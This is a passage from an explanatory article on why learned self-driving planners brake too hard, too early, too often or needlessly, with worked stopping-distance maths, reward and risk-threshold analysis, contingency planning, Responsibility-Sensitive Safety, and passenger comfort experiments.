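# Safety and passenger comfort in learned driving planners: why they brake too hard, too early or too often

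## Braking, jerk and how a learned planner drives

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides, several times a second, where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should be going. Engineers used to write planners as rules, such as keeping a set gap or stopping at a given line. A learned planner is a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in a simulator. Training it to avoid collisions can make the car brake harshly, long before it needs to, or for no reason that anyone on board can see. Passengers dislike this, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

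### One planning cycle

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the traditional design as separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can inspect each module fairly easily, but every handover between modules discards information. End-to-end systems train the whole chain together to improve the final plan. Many keep recognisable parts, such as a map or a list of nearby objects, and the cycle runs in much the same order in both designs.

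A learned planner's driving starts with sensing. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes an encoder that combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals over time into a picture of the objects around the car. The chipmaker NVIDIA tested its planner *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) with only two front-facing cameras and the car's own recent motion as input.

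The next step is to forecast what other road users will do. A car needs to brake for a cyclist near the kerb only if she is about to swing out, so much of its braking depends on these forecasts. Waymo's system makes them explicitly, but *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) points out that several end-to-end methods skip explicit forecasting. Any anticipation in those methods happens inside the network, where engineers cannot easily inspect it.

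The planner then outputs a trajectory, a list of future positions with a time for each. When the points get closer together, the car is slowing. The planner in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) outputs eight points covering four seconds, while Alpamayo-R1 outputs 64, a tenth of a second apart. Trajectories have largely replaced direct pedal and steering commands. According to Guan and colleagues, their appeal is that a program can check a trajectory for collisions, road edges and comfort before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

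A controller turns the trajectory into braking, throttle and steering. In Rowe and colleagues' simulator, the controller fills in the path in 0.1-second steps, compares the car's speed with the planned speed and sets an acceleration to close the difference. Some roughness can therefore come from the controller rather than the planner. A controller can also hide a planner's weaknesses by compensating for them.

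The car never follows a plan to its end. Rowe and colleagues' planner replaces the plan every half-second, and a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 m in that time. Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds to compute a new plan, during which the car would travel about 1.5 m at the same speed. Replanning lets the car respond to a child running into the road. But successive plans can differ on whether to slow down, and passengers feel this as a dab on the brakes.

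### Deceleration, jerk and the room to stop

Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, in metres per second squared, and it is called deceleration when speed is falling. A car slowing at 2 m/s² loses about 7 km/h every second. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed. A driver who squeezes the brake pedal and reaches 4 m/s² after two seconds produces a jerk of 2 m/s³, while a computer that reaches it within a tenth of a second produces 40 m/s³. *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Vasquez and Farooq, 2019) describes jerk as a growing or shrinking force on the body. Occupants notice both acceleration and jerk, according to *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026), and comfort limits (bounds beyond which a ride counts as uncomfortable) commonly cover both.

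How hard a car must brake follows from its speed and the room it has. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* stops after *v/a* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers a distance *d* = *v*²/(2*a*). Turned round, this gives the deceleration needed to stop within *d*:

*a* = *v*²/(2*d*)

A car travelling at 15 m/s takes about 56 m and 7.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s². At 8 m/s², it takes about 14 m and just under two seconds.

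Hard braking is often the result of braking late. If the car has exactly those 56 m to stop in and starts braking one second late, the required deceleration rises from 2 to 2.7 m/s². Two seconds late makes it 4.3, and three seconds late makes it 10, which is about the limit for tyres on dry asphalt. Neither Rowe and colleagues' four-second trajectory nor Alpamayo-R1's longer one spans the 7.5 seconds of the gentle stop, so the planner has to begin such a stop before any of its plans includes the end.

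When the obstacle is also moving, the closing speed *c* replaces *v*, and the stopping formula becomes *c*²/(2*d*). Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision, *d/c*, which is the number of seconds until contact if both road users keep their present speed and direction. A car 45 m from a stationary lorry and approaching at 15 m/s has a time to collision of three seconds, as does a car 6 m behind a moving lorry and gaining on it at 2 m/s. But the first car needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² and the second at only 0.33 m/s². A braking rule based only on time to collision treats the two cases alike. It also misses tailgating, because a car travelling at exactly the same speed as the one ahead has an infinite time to collision, however small the gap.

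### Copying people and learning from penalties

Imitation learning trains a network to copy human driving. Engineers feed it camera recordings up to some instant and adjust it until its trajectory is close to the one the human then drove. NVIDIA's dataset for Alpamayo-R1 contains 80,000 hours of recordings from 25 countries. Plain imitation has no separate training term for collisions or comfort, so the network learns to drive safely and comfortably only to the extent that the recorded driving shows it how. Near-misses are rare in the recordings. Small errors also put the car in situations that no recorded driver faced, where it makes larger errors, and Rowe and colleagues argue that more data alone will not fix this.

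Learned planners can also fail to brake, or brake too late, when a collision is coming (missed braking). Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, entered an imitation-trained planner in a simulator contest. In their own trials, the car's first failure was a frontal collision in about a quarter of the drives, and in 64% of those collisions the last plan contained no deceleration. They suspect that the network had learned to continue the car's recent motion.

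Reinforcement learning can train a planner without examples of human driving. The planner drives in simulation, a formula gives each moment a numerical score called the reward, and training shifts the network towards whatever earns the highest total. How the planner drives therefore depends heavily on the formula. The careful-driver setting in Rowe and colleagues' reward deducts 3 points for a collision plus a tenth of the speed in m/s, which makes 4.5 at 15 m/s. It deducts 0.05 for each time step in which forward or sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², and the same for each time step in which jerk exceeds 5 m/s³. A collision at 15 m/s therefore counts as much as ninety such breaches. Sisask and colleagues (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use a reward of the same form, which deducts at most 0.01 per uncomfortable time step and as much as 2.5 for a collision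 at that speed. Both teams vary the weights at random between simulated drivers during training, so the traffic includes both cautious and reckless drivers.

How a planner drives depends on the simulator as well as the reward. Rothenhäusler and colleagues studied a simulator whose standard controls let the car go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. Planners trained in it learn to avoid collisions with sharp last-second manoeuvres that no occupant would accept, so their good safety scores are partly due to what the simulator permits.

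Developers combine the two methods. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on distance from the human trajectory, collisions and jerk. Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving data and now also trains with rewards and penalties in simulation. According to Waymo, an automated "Critic" assesses the result, including how comfortable the braking is.

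### The emergency brake layer

Many cars with human drivers already have automatic emergency braking. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes equipment that warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. An emergency brake layer backs up a learned planner in a similar way. It is a separate module that computes whether a collision is near and, if so, overrides the planner. It does not have to follow a route or make progress.

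Hiratsuka and colleagues added a brake layer to their planner that can only slow the existing plan, not steer. The planner replans every half-second, while the faster version of the brake layer runs ten times a second. An off-the-shelf detector finds vehicles and people in the front camera image. The program keeps those within 1.3 m of the planned path and estimates the gap to the nearest. It subtracts 2.5 m of standing room and the distance the gap would close in 0.4 seconds, to allow for delay, then applies the stopping formula to the remaining distance. If the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², the car brakes at 1.2 times the calculated value, up to a maximum of 8 m/s².

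For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, that threshold falls at a gap of 46 m. To stop at 2 m/s², the car would have had to start braking more than ten metres earlier, so a layer like this acts too late for a gentle stop. It can prevent a collision by braking hard, but it cannot make a planner that brakes late as smooth as one that brakes early.

### Four faults that look alike

Complaints about a car that "brakes badly" cover at least four things, and different people pay for them.

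A planner brakes too hard when the peak deceleration, or the jerk leading up to it, is too high. Passengers feel the braking first, and the following driver then has to match it.

A planner can brake too early even if it brakes gently. Passengers lose some time, but the traffic behind is affected more because it has to slow for a hazard that is still far off. At the extreme, Guan and colleagues warn that a planner that over-optimises short-term collision avoidance may "freeze or crawl".

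A car can also brake too often. Each brake application may be light and have a defensible reason, but passengers feel all of them, and each one slows the line of cars behind.

Needless braking is braking that wasn't needed to avoid a collision. It is popularly called "phantom braking" when nothing visible explains it. The driver behind is most at risk, because nothing on the road ahead warns them that the car will brake. Needless braking is the hardest of the four braking problems to establish, because a log records how hard, when and how often a car braked, but not what would have happened if it hadn't. A simulator can rerun the scene without the braking, but on a real road someone has to infer the outcome.

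Fixing one braking fault can worsen another. A planner that starts braking sooner can brake more softly, as the stopping formula shows, but it must act on weaker evidence and will sometimes slow for a pedestrian who was never going to cross. These faults are also hard to measure. Researchers often count hard-braking events, which are decelerations beyond a stated threshold, but this count includes emergency stops that save lives and misses cars that creep towards every green light.

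### When is the worse ride worth it?

The underlying question is when a less comfortable ride is necessary to lower the risk of collision and when it is a mistake.

Rough braking is sometimes a mistake. Vasquez and Farooq trained brake controllers for a car approaching a pedestrian who might step out, using the recorded movements of people crossing a virtual street. One controller's reward included a penalty for jerk and another's did not. Neither hit anybody in evaluation, so the rougher braking prevented no additional collisions. In the example crossing they plot, the penalty halved the mean jerk. The test was easy, though, because the car began 160 m away at 11 m/s, where a deceleration of less than 0.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop, and the controller knew exactly where the pedestrian was.

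Comfort and safety conflict when the limits on a car's motion are tight. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues tightened their limits on acceleration and jerk from the range of aggressive human drivers to one that seated passengers find normal, the share of simulated vehicles that collided rose from 1.65% to 2.27%. A car that is not allowed to brake hard has fewer ways to avoid a hazard it did not predict.

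Harsh braking can also cause a crash, so comfort and safety are not always in conflict. In the first of Hiratsuka and colleagues' trials, adding the emergency brake raised the number of scenes in which another vehicle struck the car from behind from 15 to 25, out of 150. Their simulator did not count these as the car's fault, but the researchers call abrupt braking "a genuine safety hazard" in real traffic. The figure may overstate the danger. When NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in the same simulator, the other vehicles replayed recorded paths and could not react. If the contest traffic behaved likewise, the following vehicles in some of those 25 scenes would have braked in time on a real road. However, the scoring understates the danger, because a planner that is hit from behind loses only the progress it would have made afterwards.

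## Why avoiding collisions leads to early, hard and needless braking

A planner can almost never predict a collision with certainty. At best, it can estimate the probability of one from a forecast of what other people will do. Much of the braking that passengers complain about results from calculations based on these probabilities, even when the software works as intended.

### When a small risk justifies braking

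Suppose a van is waiting in a side road. Let *p* be the probability that it pulls out and causes a collision unless the car brakes, and assume that braking now would certainly prevent the collision. Let *C*(needless) be the cost of braking when the van would have stayed put, and *C*(missed) the cost of the collision. Braking that turns out to be necessary counts as free. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*(needless). If it carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *C*(missed). Braking is the cheaper choice when

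*p* × *C*(missed) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(needless)

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*(needless) / (*C*(needless) + *C*(missed))

If the penalty is 1 for needless braking and 1,000 for a collision, the planner should brake once the probability of a collision reaches 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that probability, the car brakes needlessly about 1,000 times for every time it needs to. These decisions aren't errors, because carrying on would incur the same penalty on average, but they still make the ride less comfortable for passengers.

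The ratio of 1,000 to 1 holds only at the threshold. When the probability of a collision is 20%, four in five brakings are needless. The overall share of needless braking therefore depends on how often the car meets each level of risk, and small risks are common on city streets.

The threshold rises almost in proportion to the cost of needless braking, which is higher when there is traffic behind. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use the term "safety-critic ghost" for a harmless situation that the sensors report as dangerous. They warn that such ghosts can be dangerous when the car is going fast and another is following. Suppose each needless braking carries a 0.3% chance of a rear-end crash that also costs 1,000. The cost of needless braking then rises from 1 to 4,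 and the threshold rises to 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. A planner trained on a score that leaves out being struck from behind would brake at about a quarter of that risk.

Braking also doesn't always prevent a collision. If it prevents only half of them, its benefit is halved, so the original threshold doubles to about 0.2%.

A training reward implies such a threshold even if its designers never chose one. Rowe and colleagues' careful-driver reward deducts 0.5 points for needless braking that breaks the acceleration limit for ten time steps, and 4.5 points for a collision at 15 m/s. With these penalties alone, the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5), or 10%. Braking within the acceleration and jerk limits carries no penalty, so the reward doesn't discourage gentle needless braking unless it also rewards progress.

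All of this assumes the probabilities are right. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), who describe a risk-based planner in *RACP*, warn that prediction models usually give poor probabilities for other drivers' intentions. The difference between 0.05% and 0.2% would barely affect a model's overall accuracy, but it determines whether the car brakes.

### The price of waiting

The threshold rule compares braking now with never braking, but a real planner decides again a fraction of a second later. By then, the van may have moved or its driver may have waved the car through.

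The longer a car waits to brake, the harder it must brake to stop in time. For a car travelling at 15 m/s with 56 m in which to stop, a two-second delay raises the required deceleration from 2 to about 4.3 m/s². Suppose there is a 10% chance that a van will pull out and block the road, and that two seconds of observation will show whether it does. If the car always brakes at once, its passengers feel 2 m/s² every time. If it waits, they feel no braking in nine cases out of ten and 4.3 m/s² in the tenth.

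Which of these is the better ride depends on how fast discomfort grows with deceleration. If the two are proportional, waiting is better whenever the chance of the van pulling out is below 47%. If discomfort grows with the square of deceleration, the break-even point falls to 22%, and with the cube to 10%. Waiting therefore suits weak suspicions and early braking suits strong ones. (The comparison covers only the peak deceleration. A harder stop is also over sooner.)

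Waiting also reduces the safety margin. The car can wait three seconds before braking on dry asphalt and still stop in time, but only 2.25 seconds on a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s². A planner that waits two seconds for a clearer view has one second left on the dry road and a quarter of a second on the wet one.

A planner can also compromise by braking gently while it watches. If the car slows at 1 m/s² during the two seconds of watching, it reaches 13 m/s and then needs to brake at about 3 m/s² to stop, instead of the 4.3 m/s² it would need after waiting at full speed. If the van stays put, the car has lost 7 km/h and the passengers may not have noticed.

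The consequences of a perception error grow with speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately or brake harder later. If it is on the side of the road, the car doesn't need to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, so an error of little more than 3% of the distance is enough to confuse them. If the car waited two seconds to get a better look, it would then have to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in time.

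### Planning for everything that could happen

A planner could prepare for anything that other road users are physically able to do, instead of relying on doubtful probabilities, but it would soon have no path it could treat as clear. A car in the next lane that accelerates sideways at only 1 m/s² moves half a metre in one second, 2 m in two seconds and 4.5 m in three, which is more than the width of a typical lane. A planner that looks three seconds ahead would therefore have to allow for every neighbouring car moving into its way. Mustafa and colleagues describe the result as premature braking for unlikely futures, which is uncomfortable for passengers and confusing for other road users.

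Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the motorway example of a cautious driver who might fear that the car in front is hiding a stationary one and will swerve around it at the last moment. At 30 m/s, even a car that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 m back to be safe from this, but motorway drivers commonly follow much more closely. Some situations have no safe action. A car with others on every side cannot prevent them from hitting it, and it could rule out that risk only by staying off the road.

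Robotics researchers call the extreme case the freezing robot problem, which Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause explained in 2010. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that the robot forecasts each person's path separately, and the uncertainty around each forecast grows over time. Before long, the uncertain regions cover the whole floor. The planner then classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a wild detour where a person would walk straight through.

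Trautman shows that forecasting more precisely isn't enough to solve this problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk, those paths would eventually leave it no gap as the crowd grew. People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Two friends walking side by side will part for someone coming the other way, but a robot that forecasts their paths as if it weren't there will never predict the gap that its own approach would open.

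Trautman therefore forecast the robot and the people jointly, giving a low probability to any combination of paths in which two of them come too close. In 488 runs through a university dining hall at lunchtime, a planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. Excessive caution also caused a collision in one run, when the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. These results apply only partly to roads, where speeds are much higher and lanes and priority rules settle many encounters, but merging into dense traffic poses the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car that changes lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust will block traffic in most societies.

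Counting on cooperation is also risky, because the other driver may not give way. Trautman rejects a model in which everyone yields to the robot, since it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, evidence that a person won't move accumulates and eventually outweighs the expectation that they will.

Human drivers also seem to expect other vehicles to follow traffic norms until they start to break them. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a computer model of how people avoid crashes. When the model used physics alone to predict how other vehicles would move, its predictions included cars in the next lane swerving across, and it took evasive action without cause. The researchers then weighted its predictions towards traffic norms, such as staying in lane, and relaxed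 the weighting for any vehicle that had started to break them. This version closely reproduced human responses in three kinds of conflict, including one not used to set its parameters.

### Keeping a safe branch open

Contingency planning lets a car safely wait to see what the van does before deciding whether to brake. An ordinary planner looks for one trajectory that is acceptable whatever the van does, which usually means braking. A contingency planner computes a short opening stretch followed by several continuations, such as driving on if the van stays and stopping if it pulls out. The opening stretch has to be safe in both cases, but each continuation only has to suit one.

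The survey *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this approach from reactive methods, which change plan only after the car has detected the event. A contingency planner keeps both continuations available until the other driver's intention is clear, for example when its probability is above 95%. Below that threshold, the planner keeps the option of stopping even if the van will probably stay.

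In Mustafa and colleagues' version, the planner first samples many possible opening stretches and discards any that would be too risky under at least one of the other driver's possible intentions. For each remaining stretch and each intention, it picks the best continuation. It then adds the opening's penalty to the probability-weighted penalties of its continuations and chooses the combination with the lowest total. The car drives the first part, observes what the other vehicle does, updates the probabilities and starts again. As a lane change by the neighbouring car becomes more likely, the opening stretch shifts from accelerating to slowing down, so passengers feel a gradual response.

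The stopping branch still determines when the car must act, and that point depends on how hard the planner may brake in that branch. At 15 m/s, a branch limited to 3 m/s² has to begin 37.5 m from the obstacle, while one allowed 8 m/s² can begin at 14 m. Allowing harder braking in the emergency branch therefore makes most rides smoother, but it makes the ride much worse on the rare occasions when the car uses that branch.

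In *Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues tested keeping harder braking in reserve. Their planner looks for a fast route, then proves that the car could still stop safely from some point along it. They set the normal braking limit between 0.8 and 1.5 m/s² and the reserve limit between 1.6 and 2.2 m/s². On a simulated 100-metre road, the car averaged a higher speed than it did when every plan had to end in a stop. The test was simple, and even its harder braking was mild compared with real emergency braking.

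The method depends on when the planner commits to a branch. According to *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025), a planner that commits too early may pick the wrong branch because the other driver's intention is still uncertain. The paper shows how to compute the last moment at which both branches are still possible. That calculation assumes the hardest available braking on the shorter branch, so a planner that always waited until then would make an emergency stop every time the hazard was real.

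*LookOut* (2021), which describes a contingency planner with learned predictions, warns that postponing the decision is safe only if the predicted futures are diverse and include unlikely ones. Covering them takes a lot of computation, since three vehicles with three possible intentions each produce 27 combinations. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a generative model to produce a set of joint futures that all begin the same way.

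### Plans that change every half-second

Replanning also makes braking jerky when the estimated probability of a collision fluctuates around the braking threshold, even if each plan is reasonable on its own. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.08% in one cycle, 0.12% in the next and 0.09% in the one after that. The car carries on, brakes and then releases the brake, although hardly anything outside has changed. If its deceleration switches between zero and 2 m/s² within a fifth of a second, the jerk is 10 m/s³ each time.

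Learned planners often choose among several candidate trajectories, which can also make their plans inconsistent. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) notes that a planner that chooses afresh in every frame may alternate between acceptable paths with different speeds. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives an example using plans made half a second apart. The speed profiles from two comparison planners changed between successive plans by more than the permitted amount, while those from CodeWAM, which uses the previous plan as a reference, stayed within it. The comparison covers only plans, and a controller might have smoothed out part of the difference before passengers felt it.

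Most remedies give the planner some memory. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) matches new candidate paths to the one the planner chose earlier, and introduces a measure of how far successive predictions disagree. On this measure, *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports 1.04 m at a horizon of four seconds, 0.15 m less than the earlier method. Such averages can hide the cases that matter to passengers, such as a planner that produces nearly identical plans for minutes and then switches twice between going and stopping.

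*Seeing Is Not Steering* goes further and starts each new plan from the car's current acceleration, which then moves towards its new value with a time constant of 0.6 seconds. If braking increased from zero to 2 m/s², the jerk would start at about 3.3 m/s³, and the change would be roughly two-thirds complete after 0.6 seconds.

Relying on earlier plans can also cause errors. *Not All History Helps* (2026) observes that when a car brakes, stops or pulls away again, the speed trend in its earlier plans may no longer fit the situation. A planner that gives its last plan too much weight will keep moving towards a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The system in that paper therefore adjusts this weight. Schumann and colleagues' model of human drivers keeps extending its current plan until enough surprise has built up, then makes a new one.

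How long a car can safely wait to confirm a hazard before braking depends on the stopping distance available. At 15 m/s, waiting one extra half-second cycle raises the required deceleration from 2 to 2.3 m/s² for a hazard 56 m away, but from 5.6 to 9 m/s² for one 20 m away. Requiring a second look is therefore reckless for close hazards, though it adds little braking for distant ones, and no fixed amount of smoothing suits both.

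### Weighing a small risk against a large jolt

Developers have to give the planner a mathematical rule for comparing comfort with safety. The choice of rule matters most when the risk is small and removing it takes a large jolt. Suppose the planner has three options, with discomfort measured on the scale above, where one needless hard braking counts as 1.

| Plan | Collision risk | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
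| Carry on | 0.05% | 0 |
| Ease off | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| Brake hard | 0.01% | 1 |

A *weighted sum* converts everything to one scale and adds it up. With a collision penalty of 1,000, the total is 0.5 for carrying on, 0.4 for easing off and 1.1 for braking hard, so the car eases off. If the developers raise the collision penalty to 10,000, the totals become 5, 3.1 and 2, and the car brakes hard. Reinforcement learning usually works this way, because the reward is a sum of penalties. The behaviour changes with the weights, and developers have no standard value for the penalty on a jolt.

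With a *constraint*, the planner picks the most comfortable plan whose risk is below a set ceiling. The car brakes hard with a ceiling of 0.02%, eases off with 0.04% and carries on with 0.06%. At 0.06%, the planner ignores the difference between a risk of 0.01% and one of 0.05%. But a tiny change in the estimated risk can change the plan abruptly if it crosses the ceiling. If the ceiling is below 0.01%, no plan qualifies and the planner needs a fallback. Zheng and colleagues state the general problem in this form, as a required minimum probability of staying safe, and note that solving it exactly is intractable.

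*Strict priority* for safety means choosing the plan with the lowest risk and considering comfort only to break ties. The car would brake hard even if that lowered the risk by only one in a billion. Since two estimated risks are almost never equal, comfort would have almost no influence. Developers can avoid this by treating risks within some margin as ties, but then they have to choose the margin, just as they would have to choose a ceiling.

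Planners commonly combine a weighted sum with a hard limit. Mustafa and colleagues minimise a weighted sum that includes jerk, subject to a ceiling on risk. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. If no plan meets the ceiling, the car takes the least risky plan it can physically drive. Developers can also put the ceiling on discomfort and minimise risk beneath it. This prevents a violent response to a false alarm, but also to a child in the road, and the experiments with hard limits on jerk show the resulting increase in collisions.

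In a fourth plan, the car waits and then brakes sharply, with a risk of 0.04% and a discomfort of 1.5. Easing off is both safer and more comfortable, so no sensible weighting would favour the fourth plan. The other three plans form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in the other. Comfort and safety conflict along this frontier, but a planner that waits and then brakes sharply can improve both.

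The mathematical form of the objective affects which parts of the frontier a planner can reach. If easing off carried a collision risk of 0.048%, it would still be on the frontier, but a planner using a weighted sum would not choose it at any collision penalty. The car would carry on if the penalty were below 2,500 and brake hard if it were above. A planner that capped collision risk at 0.049% would ease off. A planner that alternates between ignoring hazards and braking hard may therefore need a different formulation, because adjusting its weights won't make it ease off.

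### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a worked rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a constraint that does without collision probabilities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces "anything that could happen" with a list of reasonable assumptions about other road users. For following another car, the assumptions are that the car in front will brake no harder than *b*(front), and that the car behind will take a response time *ρ* to react, during which it might still accelerate at up to *a*. After that, it will brake at no less than *b*(own). If *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* that of the car in front, the minimum safe gap is

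*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*(own)) − *u*² / (2*b*(front))

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the car behind covers before it reacts. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front.

For two cars travelling at 15 m/s, with a response time of half a second, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that could brake at 8 m/s², the gap depends heavily on how hard the following car would brake. These values are only illustrative, because the paper leaves them for regulators to set.

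| Braking by the following car | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 58 m | 3.8 |
| 4 m/s² | 26 m | 1.7 |
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 1.0 |

A car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s², to keep its passengers comfortable, has to leave a gap so large that other drivers will keep filling it. Doubling the response time to one second lengthens the middle gap from 26 to 38 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the gap would be 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that this assumption treats every car ahead as stationary, and that traffic could not flow normally under it.

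RSS also determines when braking starts. Once the gap falls below the minimum, the following car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b*(own) or harder until the gap is safe again. Suppose it is following at exactly 26 m, with *b*(own) at 4 m/s², and the car in front slows from 15 to 14 m/s. The minimum gap rises to 27.5 m. If the following car does nothing for half a second, it must then brake at 4 m/s², even though the car in front slowed by less than 4 km/h. If it slows at 2 m/s² during that half-second instead, its speed drops to 14 m/s, the minimum gap falls to 23 m, and it doesn't have to brake harder.

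Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the constraint for extreme cases, and intend a separate planner that optimises comfort to keep the car well away from it in normal driving. The car jolts when the planner drives right up to the boundary, which a learned planner may do if its training rewards progress and it has no information about where the boundary lies.

Under these assumptions, a car that obeys the rule provably will not hit the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than *b*(front) and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified this result for motion along the lane with a computer theorem prover. *Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, adapts RSS to assist human drivers and argues that other braking profiles can keep the same guarantees. But the proof does not cover needless braking. If the front car was never going to brake hard, any slowing to restore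 the gap was needless in hindsight. The choice of *b*(front) therefore sets a rate of false alarms, much as the ratio of costs does in the threshold rule.

### Would better prediction remove the conflict?

One view is that the trade-off between safety and comfort is unavoidable, because the future is uncertain and a collision is far worse than a jolt. The opposite view is that bad braking results from bad prediction and will disappear as models improve. A worked example shows how far each view is right.

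Suppose a car passes 10,000 people standing near the kerb, and ten of them will step out. A crude model gives each of the 10,000 a 0.1% probability of stepping out. Braking for everyone produces 9,990 needless brakings and no collisions, while braking for no one produces ten collisions. With a penalty of 1 for each needless braking and 1,000 for each collision, the totals are nearly equal, at 9,990 and 10,000. A better model picks out 100 people who are looking at the road or leaning forward, including nine of the ten who will step out. If the car brakes only for those 100, it brakes needlessly 91 times and has one collision, for a total penalty of 1,091.

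Better prediction has reduced the penalty by almost nine-tenths, but safety and comfort still conflict because the one remaining collision is among 9,900 people who look harmless, and preventing it would mean braking for all of them. If safety took strict priority, the car would still brake 10,000 times, even with the improved model.

Better sensing can reduce both missed dangers and ghosts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independent sensing systems that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a danger with probability *q*, and their errors are close to independent, the vote misses one with a probability of about 3*q*². The same holds for ghosts. With *q* at one in 1,000, both error rates fall to about three in a million. Raising the braking threshold of a single system would reduce ghosts but add misses. The gain from voting depends on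 the systems failing for different reasons, as when radar responds to irrelevant metal objects and cameras struggle in bad weather. A single network that merges all the sensor signals does not provide three separate votes.

Even a planner that knew exactly what each person would do if the car weren't there would still sometimes brake too hard or needlessly. Trautman's crowd would still block the robot, because the robot wouldn't know how people respond to it. Prediction also can't help much with a child who runs out from behind a parked van. If she appears 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the car must brake at more than 9 m/s² to stop in time. At 8 m/s, it needs only 2.7 m/s². Driving slowly past parked vans makes the ride both safer and smoother but the journey longer, so some apparent conflicts between safety and comfort are really conflicts between either of them and speed.

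The argument from unequal costs shows that a planner on the frontier, with given sensors, predictions and speed, cannot brake less without accepting more risk. It doesn't show that any particular planner is on the frontier. Vasquez and Farooq's controller was off it, at least in their easy test, since a penalty on jerk smoothed its braking without anyone being hit. One such improvement proves that a planner was off the frontier, but no experiment can prove that a planner is on it, because a failed attempt to improve both comfort and safety may only mean that nobody has yet tried the right change.

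## What passengers find uncomfortable, in experiments and surveys

To weigh a jolt against a risk of collision, a developer has to know how uncomfortable the jolt is for passengers. Researchers study this by asking people about the motion they experience in simulators and cars. Their results agree fairly well on how much deceleration passengers accept, but very poorly on how much jerk.

### From "excellent" to "terrible"

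One of the most detailed scales comes from de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They seated 23 staff and students of Delft University of Technology in the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed and their hands in their laps while the platform pushed them forwards, backwards or sideways, 136 times in random order. In each push, acceleration rose to a peak between 0.4 and 2 m/s² and then reversed, with peak jerk between 1 and 15 m/s³.

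Participants rated each push against a reference push that counted as 100, so one that felt twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards, they wrote down the number they would give to each of seven verbal ratings, from "excellent" to "terrible". This allowed the researchers to convert everyone's scores to a common scale from 1 to 7. For a smooth backward push, which is what a forward-facing passenger feels when a car brakes, the relation they fitted is

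discomfort = constant + 2.54*A* − 0.052*J*

where *A* is the peak acceleration and *J* the peak jerk. Raising the peak acceleration from 1 to 2 m/s² therefore makes the push 2.5 points worse. Raising the jerk from 5 to 15 m/s³ makes it half a point better, which is the opposite of what most engineers would expect.

A second analysis gave limits for each verbal rating. A backward push is "good" up to 0.79 m/s², "so-so" up to 1.13, "bad" up to 1.79, "very bad" up to 2.02 and "terrible" above that. The researchers suggest "so-so" as the acceptable limit. On this scale, passengers would call even the 56 m stop from 15 m/s, at 2 m/s², "very bad". Keeping within 1.13 m/s² would lengthen the stop to about 100 m.

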